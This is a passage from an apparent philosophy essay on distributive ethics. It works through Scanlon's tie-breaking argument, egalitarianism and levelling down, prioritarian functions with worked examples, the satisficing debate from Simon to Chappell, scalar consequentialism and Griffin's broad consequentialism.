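Most philosophers want to save the five. Cohen, in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, notes that this includes many non-consequentialists who share Taurek's suspicion of adding up people's well-being. Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), offered them a way to save the larger number without a sum. Scanlon's theory assesses moral principles by the objections that individuals could raise to them, one person at a time. The argument goes roughly like this:

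1. If the rescuer can save either David or one other person, Ann, their claims are equally strong and balance each other.
2. Now put Bob beside Ann, so that the same act would save both.
3. If the rescuer still treats the choice as a tie, Bob's presence has made no difference. He can object that his life has counted for nothing.
4. The rescuer should therefore let Bob's claim break the tie and save Ann and Bob.

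The same reasoning works for five. The rescuer compares David's loss only with Ann's, never with a combined loss, and then notices that someone is left over.

Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that the argument still adds claims together. Bob's claim against David, taken alone, is no stronger than Ann's. It decides the matter only because Ann's claim is already on the same side, so the rescuer is weighing a pair against an individual. A follower of Taurek can also deny that Bob counts for nothing, since a coin toss gives him the same chance as everyone else.

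The first step has a weakness too. Two claims might fail to outweigh each other without being exactly equal, just as P and R have no ranking for an official who refuses to trade one person's well-being against another's. If two claims were exactly equal, the smallest addition to one side would break the tie. But if saving Ann would also cure Bob's headache, few people would think that this settles whether she or David should live. The claims that the argument treats as balanced may therefore not be exactly equal.

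The argument also needs a view about what makes claims equally strong. In the choice between P (10, 9 and 2) and Q (7, 6 and 5), each person stands to gain or lose 3 units. If only the size of the change matters, the third person's claim balances the first person's, and the second person's claim breaks the tie in favour of P. If a claim is stronger the worse off the person is, the third person's claim is stronger than either of the others, and Q may win.

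### Inequality as a bad feature of outcomes

Larry Temkin, a leading defender of egalitarianism, distinguishes several meanings of equality in *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014). Two of them, universality and impartiality, require principles to cover everyone and favour nobody. Another, which he calls equality as comparability, concerns how people fare relative to one another. If he gives Andrea one piece of candy and Rebecca two, Andrea will immediately call it unfair. Temkin thinks inequality is bad when and because it is unfair in this comparative way.

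In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarians. *Telic* egalitarians think that inequality makes an outcome worse. *Deontic* egalitarians aim at equality for some other moral reason, such as a right to equal shares. They disagree about inequality that arises without wrongdoing. Suppose we are about to share out some goods equally, and a gust of wind scatters them unequally. Telic egalitarians have a reason to gather them up and start again. Deontic egalitarians may think only that people who distribute goods must do so equally, in which case they have no such reason.

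Parfit's other test is a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. In one version, half the people have 100 units of well-being and the other half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. The two halves don't know of each other, so the inequality causes no envy or domination and involves no injustice. Someone who still thinks the second version is better because the first is unequal must be a telic egalitarian.

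Telic egalitarians usually weigh equality against the amount of well-being, and Parfit observes that they have no principled way of fixing the weights. An official might subtract some multiple of the gaps between people from total well-being. The gaps come to 16 in P, 4 in Q and 0 in R, where each of the three people has 4. Subtracting 0.4 times the gaps gives 14.6 for P, 16.4 for Q and 12 for R, so the official chooses Q. Subtracting twice the gaps gives −11, 10 and 12, so the official chooses R.

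### Levelling down

The official who chooses R prefers an outcome in which all three people are worse off than in Q. Parfit calls this kind of view strong egalitarianism. The official who uses 0.4 is a moderate. With three people, raising the best-off person by one unit adds 1 to the total and 2 to the gaps, so the outcome still improves by 0.2. This official never considers an outcome better, all things considered, if it is worse for some people and better for nobody. Moderates can therefore accept Sen's welfarism, which requires an outcome to get better as well-being rises.

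The objection that Parfit named "levelling down" also applies to moderates, because they must still say that R is better than Q *in one way*. If a disaster blinded everyone who could see and helped none of the blind, they would have to say that something about the result was good. Every egalitarian agrees that blinding people would be wrong, but that doesn't answer the objection that nothing about the result is good.

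Temkin accepts the implication. In a passage that Parfit quotes, he says that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everybody is, and adds that equality is not all that matters. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces the objection's appeal to a deeper assumption, which he calls the Slogan. According to Crisp, in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, the Slogan is that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

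The Slogan has trouble with the non-identity problem, because choosing ten lives at 5 over ten other lives at 8 seems worse but is worse for nobody. Temkin also asks whether it would be bad if the most evil murderers fared better than the kindest saints, even if this was bad for none of them. Parfit rejects the idea that anyone deserves to suffer because he doubts that we have the necessary kind of free will, not because deserved punishment benefits nobody. He concludes that the levelling down objection has great force but is not decisive.

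That seems right. Someone can reject the Slogan because of the ten lives at 5 and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Temkin removes one reason for the objection, but many people find the blindness case more convincing than any principle behind it.

Railton (2006), in *The Problem of Well-Being*, applies a similar test to respect itself. Suppose some people have a gene that makes their respect for others less likely to weaken under stress or fear. Removing the gene from future generations would make respect more equal. Railton, a consequentialist, asks what could be said for removing it, and suggests that we value more respect, not equal amounts of it. His example concerns how much respect people feel, so it leaves open whether a government owes all its citizens the same consideration.

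### The priority view

Parfit suspected that many people who talk about equality really want to help the worse off because they are badly off, not because others are doing better. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On the priority view, the case for helping someone likewise depends only on how well off that person is, not on how they compare with others.

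When the view concerns the value of outcomes, we can write it as

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

where each *w* is a person's well-being and *f* is a function that keeps rising, but ever more slowly. Since *f* rises, every benefit makes the outcome better, and there is no respect in which levelling down improves anything. Since it rises more slowly at higher levels, a unit of well-being adds more to the value of the outcome when it goes to someone who has less. The square root and the logarithm both behave in this way:

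| Option | Total | Sum of square roots | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (10, 9, 2) | 21 | 7.58 | 5.19 |
| Q (7, 6, 5) | 18 | 7.33 | 5.35 |
| R (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 6.00 | 4.16 |

An official who uses square roots chooses P, and one who uses logarithms chooses Q. Moving from Q to P lowers the third person from 5 to 2. With square roots, this loss counts for 0.82 and the two gains together for 1.07. With logarithms, the loss counts for 0.92 and the gains for 0.76. Both officials give priority to the worse off, but they disagree about how much. An official who uses fourth roots would still choose P, while one who uses fifth roots would choose Q by a tiny margin.

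The divided world requires an even steeper function. Parfit says that someone who gives up telic egalitarianism could use the priority view to explain why everyone at 140 is better than half at 100 and half at 200. But neither square roots nor logarithms give this result, because 100 times 200 is 20,000 and 140 times 140 is only 19,600. A function such as −1/*w* does. Parfit admits that the priority view doesn't specify how much priority to give, so a prioritarian has to settle such cases by judgement.

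Prioritarians also need to know where zero is. If we add 10 units to everyone, P becomes (20, 19, 12) and Q becomes (17, 16, 15), and P now ranks higher under the logarithm. The view should imply this change if the people really are 10 units better off, but not if we have only relabelled the scale. Someone who compares totals for a fixed group doesn't have this difficulty.

Temkin argues in *Equality, priority or what?* that priority is no substitute for equality. Andrea's complaint about the candy shows why someone might agree. Andrea has as much as she would if Rebecca had received only one piece, so a prioritarian can regret that Andrea doesn't have more but can't agree that Rebecca's second piece makes Andrea's treatment unfair.

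### Two places for distribution

Anyone who thinks that distribution matters can count it as part of the value of outcomes or include it in a principle about how to act. A pure consequentialist has to do the first, as telic egalitarians do, and as prioritarians do when they use *f* to rank outcomes. Some rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by rules and rules by their results, do the same. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes views that assess rules by how much utility they produce and how equally they spread it.

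In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome instead treated unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. In Diamond's case, if the official hands the medicine to one person without tossing a coin, the other is harmed both by missing out on it and by being treated unfairly. The coin toss then has the larger expected total, so an official who adds up well-being can prefer it. Unfair shares could be treated the same way. If people lost one further unit of well-being for each unit they fell below the average, the third person's 2 in P would become −3, and the total would fall to 16, against 17 for Q.

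This approach also changes the levelling-down case, because if the disaster removes an unfairness, it does some good to those who were already blind. Parfit found that hard to accept. He argued that no plausible theory of self-interest implies that it would be better for a person if strangers they had never heard of were just as badly off. Broome's view is more plausible in the medicine case, where an official has ignored somebody's claim, than in the case of the ocean that nobody has crossed.

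The deeper worry for the pure consequentialist is what "unfair" means. If it means that someone gets less than others owe them, this account of the good contains a principle about what people owe each other, and the right no longer follows from the good alone. A pure consequentialist could reply that luck can be unfair even when no one has failed in a duty, as when the wind scatters the goods. This reply still derives the right from the good alone, but it commits its defenders to thinking that natural inequality is bad, which many people who object to unfair officials don't believe.

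The priority view raises a similar question about the source of *f*. In *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, Arneson combines the view with act consequentialism. He calls the size of a benefit its "plain value", and adjusts this to get its moral value, using considerations from "the theory of right, the doctrine of what we owe to one another". This makes his theory an impure form of consequentialism, even though an official who follows it only maximises V. A pure consequentialist could use the same formula, but would have to hold that a benefit to someone badly off improves the world more than the same benefit to someone better off, regardless of what anyone owes them.

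Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve tested this claim in 2009 with a case involving only one person. In Arneson's version, Robinson Crusoe can swim with sharks, which is fun but might kill him, or climb palm trees, which is safe but dull. Suppose swimming gives him an even chance of a life worth 10 or 2, and climbing gives him 5 for certain. Swimming has higher expected well-being, 6 against 5. But an official who averages the logarithms of well-being gets 1.50 for swimming and 1.61 for climbing, and so must advise Crusoe to climb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this arbitrary, because nobody else is affected and a person may accept a risk of loss for a larger gain of their own. They conclude that priority for the worse off depends on conflicts between different people's claims, which the priority view leaves out.

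Arneson replies that Crusoe ought to be cautious, because what makes a short life especially bad for other people makes it especially bad for him. He adds that prioritarians respect the separateness of persons in a way that utilitarians need not. A utilitarian government could maximise pleasure by measuring the total in each region, without knowing how many people lived there. A prioritarian government would have to know who felt the pleasure and how well the rest of that person's life had gone. This answers the charge that prioritarians treat persons like petrol tanks, but it doesn't explain why concern for Crusoe should override his well-informed choice. A pure consequentialist who adopts the priority view has to either accept that it should or find a function that applies only between people.

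Putting distribution into a principle about how to act avoids these problems. A deontic egalitarian can choose Q because the third person has a claim to a fairer share. She can also find nothing good in levelling down and leave Crusoe to decide for himself. Pure consequentialists can't accept this without giving up their whole thesis, because if P is the better outcome and the official must still choose Q, the value of outcomes doesn't determine what is right. Egalitarians must also give up the claim that the divided world would be better if everyone had 140.

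### Equal status and equal shares

Arneson believes that much of equality's appeal comes from a confusion. He accepts that all persons have the same basic moral status, though he can't fully justify it. The best account he knows is that all persons have a capacity for rational agency above some threshold. But people differ in that capacity, and he has no good explanation of why differences affect status below the threshold but not above it.

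Equal status excludes some views. If morality consists of natural rights, everyone must have the same ones. If it consists of producing good outcomes, the same amount of the same good must have the same value whoever gets it, and any principle of fair distribution must apply to everybody alike. Arneson argues that equal status implies nothing about how much each person should have. Treating people as equals means treating them as the correct moral principles require, and we still have to find out what those principles are. Utilitarians, prioritarians, egalitarians and believers in property rights can all apply their principles evenly.

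Ronald Dworkin, whose answer Arneson reports in a note, thought that more does follow in politics. A government must show equal concern for all its citizens, and Dworkin held that equal concern, properly interpreted, requires that none be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. This is a serious argument, since a government that writes the rules of property can't treat the resulting shares as a matter of chance. But the conclusion depends largely on what counts as the proper interpretation. A utilitarian official also claims to show equal concern, and will interpret it as equal weight for each citizen's gains and losses. Arneson allows that equal status might be one premise in an argument for equal shares, and denies only that it is enough by itself.

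Other egalitarians agree with Arneson that equal status doesn't require equal amounts of anything. Hausman (2014) mentions egalitarians who care about respect and about preventing some people from dominating others, and only indirectly about how much people have. On this view, the third person in P might have a complaint if having 2 left them at the mercy of the other two, but not merely because the others had 10 and 9. Arneson doubts that even relationships of equality are valuable in themselves, because the unequal standing of teachers and students, or doctors and patients, often serves everyone well.

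Temkin's defence doesn't rest on equal status. He separates comparative fairness from impartiality, so he can grant that an official who chooses P has been impartial and still hold that P is unfair. Critics may ask whether "comparatively unfair" means more than "unequal". He can reasonably answer with the candy example, in which Andrea objects because nothing about her or Rebecca justifies the difference. That lack of justification is a good reason to split the candy evenly when there are three pieces and no way of making more. In the choice between P, Q and R, the total amount is not fixed, and an even split leaves everyone with 4. The first two people can point out that the third gets only 1 unit more in Q than in R, while they get 3 and 2 more. Even someone convinced that inequality is unfair still has to decide how much well-being is worth giving up to avoid it.

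## Is it irrational to settle for less than the best? The satisficing debate (1955–2020)

Suppose the official has settled every question about distribution and decided that P (10, 9 and 2) is a better outcome than Q (7, 6 and 5). They might still choose Q because they think its total of 18 units is enough. The dispute is about whether this choice can be rational and right when the official knows P is better and could choose it just as easily.

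### Simon's house seller

The idea of aiming at enough comes from economics, where theorists had usually assumed that people compare all their options and take the best. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that anyone can do the necessary calculations in a complicated situation. He proposed a simpler procedure:

1. Set an aspiration level, the lowest result that would be satisfactory.
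2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first that meets the level.
4. Raise the level if satisfactory options turn out to be easy to find, and lower it if they are hard to find.

Simon's example is someone selling a house who wants at least $15,000. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory. Accepting $16,000 can be rational because offers often arrive one by one, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. A seller who accepts $16,000 on Monday hasn't turned down $25,000 if nobody has offered it yet. Looking for a satisfactory option can also save a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about a septillion legal sequences of sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game. In two positions he tried, a player looking for a clearly good move rather than the best one had to examine fewer than 100 sequences.

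A maximiser can accept all of this. In an appendix, Simon showed that a seller who knew the odds could calculate the best aspiration level for each day, which is the average price they would get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day they will take anything, which brings in $16,000 on average, so on the second day they should accept $16,000 or more. That plan brings in $17,333 on average, so on the first day they should accept only $20,000. This seller uses a threshold every day to get the highest expected price.

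Real sellers rarely know the odds, and Simon expected them to start with a high price and adjust it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, survey more than sixty years of research on such methods. They conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities, but can be highly effective when they don't.

### Slote's stronger claim

In 1984 the American philosopher Michael Slote applied the idea to morality, arguing that an act can be right if its consequences are merely good enough. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, distinguishes two kinds of satisficing. *Strategic* satisficers stop at "good enough" because further searching would not be worth it. *Blatant* satisficers think that a person who already knows which option is best may still choose another that is good enough. Slote held the blatant view, but Simon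 did not, since he expected a firm with several satisfactory options to choose the best one it knew of.

Slote thought the seller could rationally take the $16,000 even with both offers available, because the seller might not need more money or might already be perfectly satisfied. Slote reasoned that if people may settle for less than the best for themselves, consequentialists should let them do the same with the general good.

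Philip Pettit replied that someone who ranks A above B has a reason to choose A and can give none for choosing B. In his view, B being good enough is a reason to take it only if the person doesn't know about A. Slote could answer that he only has to show that taking B is permissible, not that there is a reason to prefer it. Mulgan thinks the permission also needs explaining, because it makes sense to pick between two identical cans of soup without a reason, but not between a better thing and a worse one.

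Slote imagines Eric, a dead warrior whom the gods reward with a wish. Eric asks them to make his family fairly well-off. They offer to make his family as well-off as possible, but he says fairly well-off will do. Slote sees nothing wrong with this. Mulgan points out that Eric has also passed over everyone outside his family, including people living in misery whom he could have helped with the same wish. In Mulgan's own version, a man called Achilles can type any number into a keypad and that many people will rise out of poverty, with no loss to himself. He types a large number that is well short of the total and says he has done enough for one day.

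Hardly anyone will accept this explanation, but Slote has trouble avoiding it. If "enough" means enough for each person, Achilles has to rescue everybody. Morality would then be about as demanding as maximising for as long as poverty exists, and Slote wanted a less demanding theory. If "enough" refers to the total good Achilles has done, he may stop.

The analogy with the seller fails because other people bear the loss from Achilles's choice. People with enough money can decline more of it for themselves, but Achilles's being satisfied gives the people he leaves in poverty no reason to accept their situation.

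Mulgan suggests that the intuitive appeal of "good enough" comes from thinking about effort. Two doctors work in an overcrowded emergency ward. Steady treats some patients, becomes exhausted and rests. Speedy treats twice as many, still feels fresh and rests anyway, leaving a few urgent cases untreated. Only Steady's rest seems justified, although Speedy leaves the ward in a better state. Effort doesn't excuse the official, since choosing P takes no more of it than choosing Q.

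### Kagan's argument for the best

Slote's difficulties don't show that people must always do the most good. Shelly Kagan argued for that in *The Limits of Morality* (1989), and Peter Vallentyne reconstructs the reasoning in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*. It has three premises:

- *Best support*: an act is permissible only if moral reasons support it better than any alternative.
- *Value always counts*: the value of an act's consequences is always a moral reason.
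- *Nothing else counts*: it is the only moral reason, except perhaps for prior constraints, such as a ban on killing the innocent.

So, within any such constraints, an act is permissible only if it has the best consequences. If none of the three policies violates anyone's rights, the official must choose P.

Vallentyne replies that "moral reason" can mean two things. *Insistent* reasons bear on whether an act is permissible, while *non-insistent* reasons bear only on whether it is morally desirable. For example, he has a moral reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, because that would make her happier, but the reason is non-insistent because a careless job wouldn't be wrong.

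*Best support* is plausible only for insistent reasons, because non-insistent reasons by definition have no bearing on what is permissible. But then *value always counts* must mean that every additional unit of value affects whether an act is permissible, which is much more controversial. A satisficer can say that value is an insistent reason up to 15 units and a non-insistent one after that. On that view, the official's 3 extra units would make P more desirable without making Q wrong.

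Vallentyne also questions *best support* itself, because an act might need only adequate support to be permissible. Someone could object that it is irrational to permit an act when the reasons favour another. He replies that it isn't a conceptual truth that moral permissibility depends on moral reasons in the way that prudence depends on prudential ones. He adds that some philosophers think even prudence doesn't require the best-supported act.

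This distinction is enough to block a proof from the meaning of the words, much as Russell's objection blocked Moore's. An official can say without contradiction that P has more in its favour but Q is permissible. However, the distinction doesn't determine which reasons are insistent. Kagan can say that all of them are, and Vallentyne accepts that the maximising view may still be true.

He objects that maximisers of the general good usually have to condemn spending money on restaurants or time on television, because someone else could benefit more. Maximising also leaves people very few options even when they sacrifice nothing for others. An egoist who must always do what is best for himself has hardly any freedom. And nobody can go beyond the call of duty if duty already requires the best. These are good reasons to want a less strict rule in one's own life, but they offer little support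 to the official, who gives up nothing by choosing P. The freedom to run one's own life probably doesn't include the freedom to settle for less on behalf of three other people.

A maximiser could also gain some freedom by changing the account of the good. Vallentyne imagines a theory on which outcomes have only three values: good if they are significantly better than the status quo, bad if they are significantly worse, and neutral otherwise. If two outcomes are both good, neither is better than the other, and a maximiser may choose either. This freedom would come from the theory of value alone, as a pure consequentialist needs. But Achilles could then say that lifting half the world's poor out of poverty and lifting all of them out are equally good outcomes, which is harder to believe than that he may choose the worse one.

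### The analogy with prudence

Pettit thinks the burden of proof lies with those who reject consequentialism. He distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, while someone who promotes it tries to make honesty more common, perhaps by telling a lie that exposes a network of liars. According to a summary by the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2009), he holds that every moral theory assumes people can identify values well enough to do one or the other. In his 1991 chapter "Consequentialism", he argues that promotion is the ordinary standard outside morality. People who care about their own health or financial security try to increase it, and nobody thinks this needs a special defence. Philosophers who claim that moral values call for a different response must therefore explain why.

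In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell describes a similar motive for maximising: once people have the right goals, it seems rational to achieve them as fully as possible. The comparison is a sensible starting point for consequentialists. But a satisficer also promotes the good, and philosophers dispute the maximising standard even in prudence, as in Slote's example of the seller.

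Like Slote's, the analogy also ignores the separateness of persons, which Vallentyne appeals to in defence of rights. Morality involves "many distinct centers of will", he writes, and nobody may kill an innocent person against her will to make a million happy people slightly happier. A pure consequentialist may still be right to combine separate lives in one ranking, but an argument from prudence doesn't show this.

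McElwee's distinction between reasons and obligations also applies here. The seller who takes $16,000 instead of $25,000 has been foolish, but nobody would say they had broken an obligation. Prudence therefore supports the claim about reasons better than the claim about obligations.

### Bradley's objection

Suppose ten people are trapped in a flooding cave and rescuers are about to bring them all out. A bystander can shut a gate so that only eight escape. Shutting it would benefit nobody, including the bystander. Say each survivor adds 10 units of value, and an outcome is good enough if it has at least 80 per cent of the best available total.

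| What the bystander does | Survivors | Value | Maximising | 80 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the gate open | 10 | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Shuts the gate | 8 | 80 | Wrong | Permissible |

The satisficer has to say that the bystander may let two people drown for no reason. Raising the threshold to 95 per cent doesn't solve the problem, because with a hundred people in the cave the bystander may still shut the gate on five of them. *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley 2006) formulates several versions of the theory and argues that all of them permit someone to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one.

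A satisficer might want to say that failing to rescue two people is permissible but shutting the gate on them is not. Consequentialists must give acts with equally valuable consequences the same moral status, so they can't make this distinction when the results are equally good. Maximisers rarely need it, since they forbid both acts whenever saving everyone is possible. Vallentyne could condemn the bystander who shuts the gate for violating two people's rights. This is one reason he combines satisficing with constraints, though the resulting theory is no longer consequentialist.

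### Tying the threshold to sacrifice

The bystander has no excuse, because leaving the gate open requires no sacrifice. Several philosophers have therefore tried to allow less than the best only where doing the best would be too demanding for the agent. Turri (2005), in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, replies to Mulgan's charge that satisficers license killing. As Chappell reports, Turri denies that a needlessly bad outcome counts as good enough. He also thinks that intuitions become less clear once doing better requires a real sacrifice, and that beyond some point people are inclined to think morality requires nothing more. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, designed a theory to meet Bradley's objections. It allows people to do less good only when the better alternatives are comparatively burdensome for them.

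Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, measures the cost in willpower. People must do the most good they can without exceeding a certain level of effort. Suppose the limit is 10 units of effort, and a donor has these options:

| Option | Effort | Good done | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gift | 2 | 50 | Wrong |
| Larger gift | 10 | 90 | Required as a minimum |
| Heroic gift | 30 | 100 | Beyond duty |

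The small gift is wrong even though it does half as much good as the heroic one, because the donor could do much more good within the limit. The bystander must leave the gate open, since that takes no effort.

Bradley had already argued that appeals to sacrifice don't save the theory, and they also face a serious problem. In a case that Mulgan uses against a different theory, a man can avoid a large financial loss only by killing his ageing uncle and inheriting his fortune. If morality never asks him to give up more than $1,000, he may kill his uncle. The limit was meant to protect people from having to give away everything they own, but it also permits murder to avoid a large financial loss.

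Chappell tries to answer this with psychology. Killers are usually vividly aware of their victims, whereas people who don't give to charity barely notice those they could have saved. Ignoring a need right in front of you shows less concern for others, so killing is normally more blameworthy than letting die. This explains many ordinary judgements, but it makes the wrongness depend heavily on the killer's attention. A nephew who arranged the murder from another country and took care not to think about it might show no worse a will than someone who throws away a charity's letter, yet most of us would judge him far more harshly.

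A satisficer also has to justify the level of sacrifice required. Mulgan thinks that a satisficer who appeals to effort can say only that morality isn't too demanding because it never requires too much, which explains nothing. Chappell offers two possible justifications. A complete theory of practical reason would specify how much weight people may give to their own interests against the good of others. A theory of blame would specify how much effort people must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others. He acknowledges that both go beyond the core of consequentialism.

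A satisficer who uses a theory of blame to decide how much good is enough relies on a moral view about adequate concern, and so is an impure consequentialist. The principle for weighing one's own interests against other people's might instead be a principle of reason, as Sidgwick thought his requirement to aim at the general good was. Either way, the additional principle need not be equal respect, because it concerns what a person can be morally required to do and could be true even if there were only one other person to help.

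Maximisers must also justify where they draw the line between right and wrong. Chappell compares maximising with the opposite view, that only the very worst option is wrong, which seems sillier but has the same structure. He also quotes Railton, who doubts that anything like the ordinary idea of wrongness begins "infinitesimally below the very best action possible". If everyone lived in a utopia, it would be strange to accuse someone of wrongdoing for losing a penny.

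### Doing without the line

Norcross and other scalar consequentialists respond by drawing no line between right and wrong. *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* (Sinhababu 2018) quotes Norcross as saying that once we know how good each option is, "there is no further fact of the form 'x is right'". On this view, once the official knows that P is better than Q by 3 units and Q is better than R by 6, the official knows everything morally relevant about the choice.

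In one of his arguments, Norcross supposes that we could persuade either Joe to give an extra $500 to charity or Jane to give an extra $499, and that only Jane's gift would take her from acting wrongly to acting rightly. A consequentialist should prefer Joe's gift because it does more good, so the change from wrong to right seems to make no difference to what anyone should want. Chappell agrees about the preference but thinks Jane's act may still have changed from wrong to right, since a fact can be real without giving anyone a reason to promote it. It remains unclear what that change would consist in.

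Sinhababu keeps the words "right" and "wrong" but treats them as matters of degree. If Betsy breaks a promise to see a film with her friend Daniel and stays home playing video games, she acts wrongly, but blowing up the cinema would have been far more wrong. A theory with only two categories puts both acts in the same one. Degrees can also give better guidance. A traveller who asks how to reach the airport would like to know that a taxi is nearly as good as the subway and that stealing a car is terrible, not just that the subway is best.

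He uses context to explain everyday talk of "the right thing to do". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. Similarly, Toby's giving 40 per cent of his income to charity is right when we compare him with most people, but may not seem right compared with giving 50 per cent.

The philosopher Rob Lawlor objects that degrees of goodness don't imply degrees of rightness. A long jump can be any distance, but an athlete either wins the competition or doesn't. Sinhababu accepts the point and argues instead from cases such as Betsy's, where our judgements about the acts themselves come in degrees. Those judgements clearly do, but there can still be a line between right and wrong, just as there is a line between winning and losing even though some losing jumps are much shorter than others.

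The appeal to context also has an odd result for the official. Q is right when people are comparing it with R, but may stop being right when somebody mentions P, even though P was available all along. Chappell doubts that anyone should care about such a shifting boundary. Anyone who thinks a scalar theory needs an idea of wrongness wants to know which acts fall below a minimum standard of decency, and a convention about words doesn't supply that standard.

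### Three questions about one choice

Chappell concludes that maximisers, satisficers and scalar consequentialists have been answering different questions. Scalar consequentialists ask how strongly moral reasons favour one act over another, which depends on how much good each would do. Maximisers ask which act a person has most reason to do, which is the best one. Satisficers ask what a person is obliged to do, which depends on what they would deserve blame for not doing, and the standard for that is "good enough". Toby may have most reason to give 50 per cent, deserve no blame for giving 40, and still do better by giving 45 than 40.

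This gives maximisers less than Kagan wanted, since he thought that people who do less than the best act wrongly, not just that they miss an ideal. A maximiser could insist that "wrong" has a meaning which no definition captures, and Chappell notes that Parfit used the phrase "mustn't-be-done" for an idea of this kind. Chappell finds such a property mysterious in a consequentialist theory, because the value of outcomes varies continuously, with no natural point at which acts become forbidden. A follower of Moore or Kagan could say that the best available act is that point, but they would then have to explain what calling it obligatory adds, if it doesn't mean that everyone who does less deserves blame.

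Chappell seems right to distinguish what we have most reason to do from what we are obliged to do, and the distinction applies to the official's problem too. If P is the best outcome and reasons depend only on outcomes, the official has most reason to choose P. Whether choosing Q would be wrong depends on the concern the official shows in choosing it. An official who picks Q because they can't bring themselves to leave the third person with 2 doesn't seem to lack concern for anyone, but one who picks it because they are tired of reading the figures does seem to. Both choices have the same consequences, so the difference has to be explained by a theory of what concern people owe one another.

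## Griffin's challenge and the attempt to build respect into the good (1985–2024)

The three officials disagree about how to get from people's well-being to a decision. One takes the largest total, one stops at 15 and one insists on equal shares. Griffin (1992), in *The Human Good and the Ambitions of Consequentialism*, treats maximising, satisficing and equalising as rival interpretations of equal respect, and doubts that the right always derives from the good in any such way. Philippa Foot had already questioned in 1985 whether people know what they mean by "the best outcome". One bold consequentialist reply to such doubts is to count respect for persons as part of what makes outcomes better.

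### Griffin's broad consequentialism

Griffin starts with what makes a single life go well. His list, which goes back to his book *Well-Being* (1986), contains enjoyment, accomplishing something with one's life, deep personal relations, certain kinds of understanding, and elements of a characteristically human existence such as autonomy and liberty. He doesn't think one deeper value underlies them all.

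Griffin says that most of us base right and wrong in some way on how well individual lives go, and think that morality is in some sense impartial between lives. Utilitarians turn this into a theory by counting only happiness, or the satisfaction of desires, and maximising it. He thinks we can instead replace happiness with his longer list of goods, and be impartial without maximising.

This makes consequentialism a much larger family than usual. Each member uses a function, in roughly the mathematical sense, that takes each person's well-being and returns a verdict on each act. Equal respect determines which function to use. An official who permits only R (4, 4 and 4), because respect requires equal shares, fails Vallentyne's test if a larger total is a better outcome, but is still a consequentialist in Griffin's broad sense. The theory is impure because the figures for well-being don't determine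 which acts are right without an interpretation of equal respect.

Some interpretations of equal respect add too much. On one of them, respecting people equally means giving each person what is *due* to them, and a parent's own children are due more from the parent than strangers are. Griffin replies that this works only if "due" means something other than "right". Suppose a father can spend £100 on his daughter's music lessons or on a stranger's medicine, and knows exactly how much good each would do. If "due" just means "what it would be right to give", then telling him to give everyone their due only tells him to do what is right. This doesn't derive right action from the good, because he still has to answer his original question of whether his daughter's claim is stronger.

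If "due" does mean something more, the rule has content, but Griffin also worries that what is due to others often depends on a "partly arbitrary picture of human agency".

### What people can know and do

A function of everyone's well-being is useful only to someone who can determine its inputs and bring themselves to act on the result. The official in the example has three reliable numbers, but a minister who reforms a pension system affects millions of people over decades in ways nobody can forecast well. Friendship and autonomy also have no common unit of measurement.

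Motivation has limits too. Parents can't suspend their love for a child whenever helping a stranger would do more good overall. If they could, they would lose one of the deep personal relations that Griffin counts among the things that make a life good.

In *Value Judgement* (1996), Griffin made human capacities a general constraint on ethics. According to *Practical, modest morality* (1997), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, he held that "ought" implies "can", so moral norms, like laws, must suit the people who have to follow them. He thought the classic ethical systems were programmes that fallible people could never carry out. He preferred to start from a small core of highly reliable beliefs and use them to reject worse ones. For example, someone who recognises an act as cruel has already made a moral judgement about it, rather than noticing a neutral fact and then deciding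 whether to disapprove. If that is so, we can know that cruelty is wrong without deriving its wrongness from a function of everybody's well-being.

Consequentialists usually answer that their theory is a standard for judging acts, not a method for making decisions. Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's remark that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress with an eye to the common good. If people do more good by following habits and affections, they should follow them. Griffin accepts that consequentialists can give people ordinary rules. But somebody still has to calculate which habits and rules do the most good, and the effects of a rule are often harder to trace than those of a single act.

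Griffin names Kagan, a defender of maximising, as an opponent. Kagan thought morality could require far more of people than they suppose. Most of us know that strangers are suffering, but this belief is much less vivid than our awareness of our own toothache. Kagan argued that if it were equally vivid, we would be much more willing to make sacrifices, so our reluctance comes from a failure of imagination and not from a fixed limit of human nature.

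This is a good reply to people who say "I can't" when they mean "I don't want to". It is less convincing as an account of a whole life, because nobody can keep millions of strangers vividly in mind. It also doesn't help with ignorance, since the minister could care intensely about every pensioner and still not know which reform is best.

Griffin's doubt suggests that some moral standards depend on what people are like as well as on what is good for them. A community that expects everyone to give a tenth of their income to the poor may have no deep reason for choosing a tenth over an eighth. It may just need a standard that people can remember and live up to. If morality contains such standards, nobody could deduce them from an account of the good alone. But the doubt doesn't show that morality needs a principle of equal respect, because it also applies to interpretations of equal respect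 that require people to promote the good.

### Foot's doubt about the best state of affairs

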